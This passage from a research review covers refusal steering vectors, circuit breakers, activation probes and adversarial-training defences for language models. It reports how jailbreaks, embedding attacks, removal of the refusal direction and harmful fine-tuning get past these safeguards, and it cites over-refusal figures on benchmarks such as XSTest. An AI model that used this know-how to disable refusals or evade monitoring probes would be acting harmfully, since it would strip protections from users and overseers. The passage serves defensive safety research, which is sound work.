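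Despite these differences, steering with any of the vectors had much the same effect on refusal rates. The researchers tested the vectors on 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every vector raised refusal of harmful prompts to at least 92% and of harmless prompts to at least 93%. Steering therefore made the model more likely to refuse in general, but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

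The style of refusal changed with the vector. The vector for requests that treat the model as a human made the model stress that it was an AI, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Several safety vectors produced moral judgments or warnings about illegality.

The refusal rates are similar partly because, at the strengths used, the models refuse almost everything, which leaves little room for the vectors to differ. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, though the vectors for non-safety categories took effect more gradually. One exception was the vector for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left refusal rates almost unchanged.

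The trade-off varies between refusal vectors. On XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation produced more refusals of harmful requests than the difference-in-means direction did at the same level of over-refusal. Better ways of finding a direction can therefore reduce the over-refusal that steering causes, even if choosing a different category of refusal doesn't.

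### How different vectors can have the same effect

Vectors can point in different directions and still share a component that controls refusal. Suppose a model's activation consists of three numbers, where the first determines whether the model refuses and the other two determine its style. Adding (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1) then increases refusal by the same amount but produces different styles. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 1 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found.

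Their analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this account. A small set of learned features was active across all 11 categories of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Steering with averages of refusal features gave roughly the same trade-off as steering with the original vectors. But when the researchers removed the safety direction, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests, so those refusals partly depend on something other than the shared component.

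Vectors that have little in common when researchers add them can also converge later in the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how refusal vectors affect later layers in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. It measures how much each connection between components contributed to the change in output. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect.

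Researchers compared a difference-in-means vector with two vectors learned by training in Gemma and Llama. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while random sets twice the size carried less than 10%. This helps explain why many different directions can control the same behaviour, since later layers process them through largely the same connections.

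Cheng and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, where attention scores determine which earlier tokens the model draws on and value vectors determine what information it takes from them. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average when the researchers held the scores at their unsteered levels, but it lost 64% when they held the value vectors at theirs. Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing the information that attention passes on, and much less by changing which tokens the model draws on.

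This may be partly because the researchers added the same vector at every token. Doing so tends to raise the attention scores of all the earlier tokens by similar amounts, but attention depends on the differences between scores.

Cheng and colleagues translated the steering vector's contribution to individual attention heads into words and found terms such as "forbidding" and "prohibition" alongside terms for harmful things. This fits the evidence from Gemma's answer about yoga that a refusal vector can represent both refusal and harmfulness. They studied only refusal and steered at only one layer per model, so other behaviours may work differently.

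### How reliable steering is

Refusal is one of the easier behaviours to steer. Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition much more widely, on 40 multiple-choice datasets covering personality traits, opinions and behaviours relevant to AI risk. They used Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

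A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The researchers measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line measures how well steering works, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

The average results hid large differences in how steering affected individual questions. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from the answer format. A model could be easier to steer towards the desired answer when it was labelled B than when it was labelled A, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the vector. In many datasets, this bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" left much of the variation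 unexplained.

How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Ranking the datasets by how well steering worked gave a similar order for both models (rank correlation 0.77). Vectors often still worked when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

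These tests measured preferences between answer labels, which may not match what a model does when it writes freely. Still, similar problems occur with refusal when a model can take actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that giving models tools lowered the refusal signal on harmful requests in four of five models. Stronger refusal steering reduced unsafe tool calls towards zero but also reduced harmless tool use.

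In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict which vectors would fail, using Llama 2 7B and 36 such datasets. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. Two measurements predicted both a larger average effect and fewer reversals.

One was the agreement between individual examples and the final vector. Every pair of answers gives its own difference vector, and steering was more reliable when these pointed in similar directions. The other was how well the vector separated the two sets of activations:

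d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| ÷ √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Here the means and variances are those of two groups of scores along the vector, one from activations with the behaviour and one from activations without it. A high d′ means that the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Developers can calculate both measurements with little effort before they steer anything, which helps them spot vectors that may be unreliable.

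Braun concluded that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The correlations are consistent with this, but a dataset that mixes several behaviours under one label would also produce scattered differences and overlapping groups. Computing the vectors from seven different types of prompt didn't solve the problem, because the vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall.

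Hewitt questions a more basic assumption, that adding more of a vector produces more of the same behaviour. If v represents refusal, 2v should represent stronger refusal. Hewitt's counterexample is a single vector that steered towards four different tasks at four strengths. Wollschläger and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring, as part of their definition of a refusal direction, that refusal increase steadily with strength. Joad and colleagues also found that refusal rose with strength. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for refusal within the ranges they tested, but not necessarily beyond them.

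Hewitt defends optimised vectors against the objection that they are less natural than averages of activations, replying that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are also strange objects, and that optimised vectors generally steer better and damage the text less. The objection would need a definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples without also excluding useful steering vectors. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist, but recommends judging interventions by strict tests of their effects instead of relying on the linear representation hypothesis.

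## From representation engineering to circuit breakers

A reading vector is the same for every input, and it affects a model only while someone keeps adding it. Zou and colleagues addressed both limits in 2023. To fit the change to the input, they computed a contrast vector for each text, which is the difference between its activations under two opposed prompts, such as instructions to be truthful and untruthful:

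v = H(x⁺) − H(x⁻)

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the text with each of the two prompts. Contrast vectors produced the 54.0% score on TruthfulQA, but they required extra computation for every input. Changing one layer alters what later layers compute, so the researchers had to start at the earliest layer they wanted to change and recompute the vector at each later one.

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves this work into training. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, supplies a target for each training text x:

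target = H(x) + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. A second copy of the model has small trainable matrices added to its attention weights, and training minimises the distance between this copy's activations and the target on the response tokens. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, which keeps the number of trained values low. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536. After training, developers add the products to the original weights, so the finished model needs no contrast prompts or extra computation.

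### Representation rerouting

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) adapted LoRRA into a defence against jailbreaks. Circuit breakers are their name for a family of methods that interrupt harmful output from inside the model, and representation rerouting is the one they developed most fully. It keeps LoRRA's added matrices and fixed copy of the original model, and it still trains on activations instead of words. It drops the contrast vector that LoRRA used to move activations towards a chosen concept. Training instead moves activations on harmful text away from their original values and is meant to leave activations on other text unchanged.

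Writing h₀ for an activation in the original model and h for the corresponding activation in the trained copy, the two losses are

L_harmful = ReLU(cos(h₀, h))

L_preserve = ‖h₀ − h‖₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the loss on harmful text reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one and stays at zero if the angle widens. For example, if the old activation is (2, 1), a new activation of (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, and (−1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0. The second loss is the straight-line distance between the old and new activations, so it penalises any change on text where developers want to preserve the model's behaviour.

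At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harmful + α(t/2T) L_preserve

The two weights start at (α, 0) and end at (α/2, α/2), so training at first only disrupts harmful activations, then gradually puts more weight on preserving all others.

Training harmful activations to be at a right angle to their original direction means that developers don't have to choose a target direction. An earlier method for making models forget knowledge pushed activations towards a fixed random direction, but training failed to converge when Zou and colleagues tried this for circuit breakers. They left sending harmful activations towards a refusal direction for future work, so an interrupted answer may turn into incoherent text instead of a polite refusal.

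The choice of training text also matters. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so the researchers included harmful answers without the requests that would have triggered a refusal. They also added refusals to the text on which training was meant to preserve the model's activations, which protected its capabilities but made it slightly less robust. When they started the trained model's answer with harmful text, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's before it had written anything itself. The divergence began at layer 10, the earlier of the two layers they had trained on.

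In adversarial training, the usual alternative, developers find attacks that work and train the model to resist them, but this often fails on new kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues reasoned that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways but always need the model to produce harmful text, which developers can describe in advance. Producing that text also takes many steps, and the attack has to keep working throughout. Chua and colleagues found that harm signals often return once a jailbroken model starts writing, which gives this reasoning some support. However, covering the range of harmful outputs is also difficult. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the one used in training.

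### Results and re-evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and nine types of attack. They did not train on any of the attacks, but they used stored attacks from the same benchmark to help choose their training settings.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attack success rate | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
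| MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Much of Llama-3's improvement was against three attacks that need more than an ordinary chat window, because they write the start of the model's answer or alter its internal representations. Across the other seven conditions, the average attack success rate still fell from 17.8% to 2.4%. Over-refusal nearly tripled, which the MT-Bench scores don't reflect. A Mistral model with adversarial training had an average attack success rate of 31.7%. Its rate was lower than rerouting's on the attack it was trained against (7.8% versus 11.2%) but much higher on most others.

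The researchers limited their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. Even within those limits, they underestimated the success of embedding-space attacks, in which the attacker alters the vectors that represent the input tokens instead of choosing words. They reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral, but Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, measured 100% on both. Substituting these figures raises the average attack success rate after rerouting to 12.9% for Llama-3 and 18.2% for Mistral.

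This kind of attack requires access to the model's internals, so it mostly concerns open-weight models. Schwinn and Geisler describe it as unrealistically strong for testing proprietary ones. Their result shows that the original test was too weak to support a claim of robustness against attackers with this access. It doesn't show that rerouting made models more vulnerable, because the attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers. They also mentioned ongoing work by other testers who had found handwritten jailbreaks that got past circuit breakers. Those are more worrying for ordinary chatbots because anyone can type one.

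### Monitoring instead of rerouting

A developer could also monitor the activations for signs of harm without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data as the circuit breakers. They ran the probes on every token of the response and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token was flagged as harmful. To make the comparison fair, they set the probes' thresholds so that over-refusal was about the same as with rerouting.

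The average success rate across plain requests and four attacks on Llama-3 was 32.6% without either defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, the rates were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%, though the neural network probe did better than rerouting against two of the attacks.

Monitoring therefore gave most of the benefit without changing the model. The attackers didn't know about the probes or optimise against them, so the probes might do worse against attackers who did. But a company that runs its own model can retrain a probe with little compute and combine it with rerouting. Rerouting has an advantage for open-weight models because the defence is built into the weights.

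### Training under attack

Several other defences also work on activations, but they change different things and address different threats.

| Defence | What it changes | Main threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation rerouting | Moves activations on harmful text away from their original values | Jailbreak prompts |
| Latent adversarial training | Teaches refusal while an adversary disturbs the activations | Jailbreak prompts |
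| Refusal feature adversarial training | Teaches refusal while the refusal direction is missing | Jailbreak prompts and removal of the refusal direction |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise | Fine-tuning on harmful data |
| HARC | Raises harmfulness and refusal signals together on harmful text | Jailbreak prompts |
| Decoy Direction Optimization | Adds a decoy that misleads attempts to find the refusal direction | Removal of the refusal direction |

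In latent adversarial training, an optimiser searches for small changes to the activations that make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, limited the size of the changes and applied them to the prompt's tokens at four layers. They combined this with a similar method that changes the input embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an automated search for jailbreaks fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone lowered it to 3.9%, so the adversarial changes account for only a small part of the fall. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training took about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone, while adversarial training that searches for attack prompts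 took more than 6,500 times as many.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) trained the model against a known weakness instead of searching for one. Every four training steps, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They removed this direction from the activations on some of the harmful examples and trained the model to refuse anyway. The direction is removed only during training, not when people use the finished model. The method adds about half as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning uses, and no backward passes, so it needed roughly a tenth of the compute of latent adversarial training.

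The method is based on the finding that four types of jailbreak shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal, and that restoring the refusal component disabled nearly all of them. Yu and colleagues called this a universal mechanism, which is too strong given later evidence that some successful jailbreaks leave the refusal signal active. Still, the defence helped in all three models they tested. On Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 53.3% of requests before training and 10.4% after, while a model with latent adversarial training still answered 45.0% harmfully. The success rate of an attack that uses another language model to rewrite requests fell from 29.9% to 11.5%. The remaining failures often involved languages or styles of English unlike the instructions used to compute the direction.

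### Resisting harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further on harmful examples. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make this harder by removing the information that such training would build on. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

L = L_harmless + αD_noise − βL_harmful

L_harmless is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, and training on it preserves the model's abilities. D_noise measures how far activations on harmful text are from random noise. The minus sign before L_harmful means that training makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. Using the L_harmful term without the noise term mostly changed the final layers, and stronger fine-tuning undid the defence.

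After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the highest of three learning rates, an ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model scored 0.73 on a harmfulness classifier, while the RepNoise model scored 0.12. The RepNoise model kept nearly the same MMLU accuracy and could still learn harmless tasks. The protection disappeared when the researchers froze the earliest ten layers during RepNoise training, which supports the idea that the defence has to reach deep into the model.

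RepNoise didn't improve resistance to jailbreak prompts, so it would have to supplement other defences. Higher learning rates and more data could defeat it, and it failed when attackers used a different set of harmful questions from the one in its training. The last failure is serious because a developer can't know which examples an attacker will choose. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences built in before release may have similar limits against attackers who adapt.

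Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence for this in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine types of tampering, including fine-tuning. The models included published versions of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and refusal feature adversarial training. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these defences therefore makes it safe to release a model whose capabilities would be dangerous without refusals.

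### Raising harmfulness and refusal together

HARC, which Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, follows from their finding that jailbreaks can suppress the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both. The name stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

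max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Each term is positive until its signal reaches the margin m. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive signal. HARC applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the response, to catch harm that the model detects only once it starts writing. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to its original answers.

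Training with these formulas links the two signals only indirectly, by raising both on the same harmful text. The researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps as the model changes. By the end of training, the two directions had become much more similar in the trained layers, which suggests that the indirect coupling worked.

On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC reduced average attack success across four types of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2%, compared with 12.0% for circuit breakers. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers, reduced it further, to 6.7%, but made the model refuse 48.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The model trained with HARC refused 3.5% of them, fewer than the original model's 10.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced attack success to 15.7% but raised refusals on XSTest to 23.9%. Compared with this fine-tuning, the coupling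 therefore improved robustness somewhat and reduced over-refusal more.

The gap was wider on Qwen-2.5-7B, where average attack success fell from 63.2% to 13.3% with HARC and only to 50.9% with circuit breakers. HARC was weakest against an attack that disguises requests as code, which still worked 29.0% of the time on Llama. This attack lowers both signals, so the training has little to amplify. The researchers didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke HARC, which they attribute partly to how narrowly it changes the model. That narrowness also preserves the model's other abilities.

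### Protecting the refusal direction

An attacker can remove the refusal direction from an open-weight model without any training, but defending against this usually takes hours of training for each new model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) proposed a defence that needs less computation. Attackers normally find the refusal direction by difference in means. The defence changes a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts trigger a large extra signal, the decoy, at right angles to the refusal direction. If refusal contributes (1, 0) to the difference in means and the decoy contributes (0, 10), the attacker's estimate is (1, 10), whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1. Removing the estimated direction is meant to remove mainly the decoy.

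Each altered neuron reads the activation's score along the refusal direction, a, and adds

s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

where u is the decoy direction, s and β set the strength, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The addition is small when the score is negative and grows roughly with the square of a high positive score. An optimiser chooses u so that a simulated attack does as little damage as possible. Random decoys were much less effective, with an attack success rate of 72.3% on Llama-3-8B compared with 1.8% after optimisation.

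Muhamed and colleagues compared the defence with others on six models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after an attacker removed the estimated refusal direction.

| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | Refusal feature adversarial training | Decoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
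| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 4.2% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 59.2% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

Some of the zeros are misleading because, with latent adversarial training, the Yi and Qwen models also refused almost every harmless prompt in XSTest. The comparison may also favour the decoy, since the researchers tried 30 settings per model for their own method and only three to five for each of the other methods, except on Llama-3. Their results for representation bending, another defence that trains on activations, show how much tuning can matter. A published Llama-3-8B version answered 98.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the Llama-3.1-8B version in the HARC study refused 87.8% of them.

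One run of the decoy method takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with one to 15 GPU-hours for the trained defences. Trying 30 settings could bring the total to about an hour, which is still a small amount of compute.

The decoy protects less well when attackers adapt. When they repeatedly estimated and removed new directions, up to 65% of attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded against the decoy, compared with 75% against circuit breakers and 58% against representation bending, the best of the trained defences. An automated tool that edits the weights succeeded 18.0% of the time against the decoy and 85.3% of the time against refusal feature adversarial training, even though that defence specifically trains the model to cope with a missing refusal direction. Jailbreaks that rephrase the request still worked against the decoy 37.5% of the time, about as often as against the trained defences.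 The researchers didn't consider attackers who fine-tune the model.
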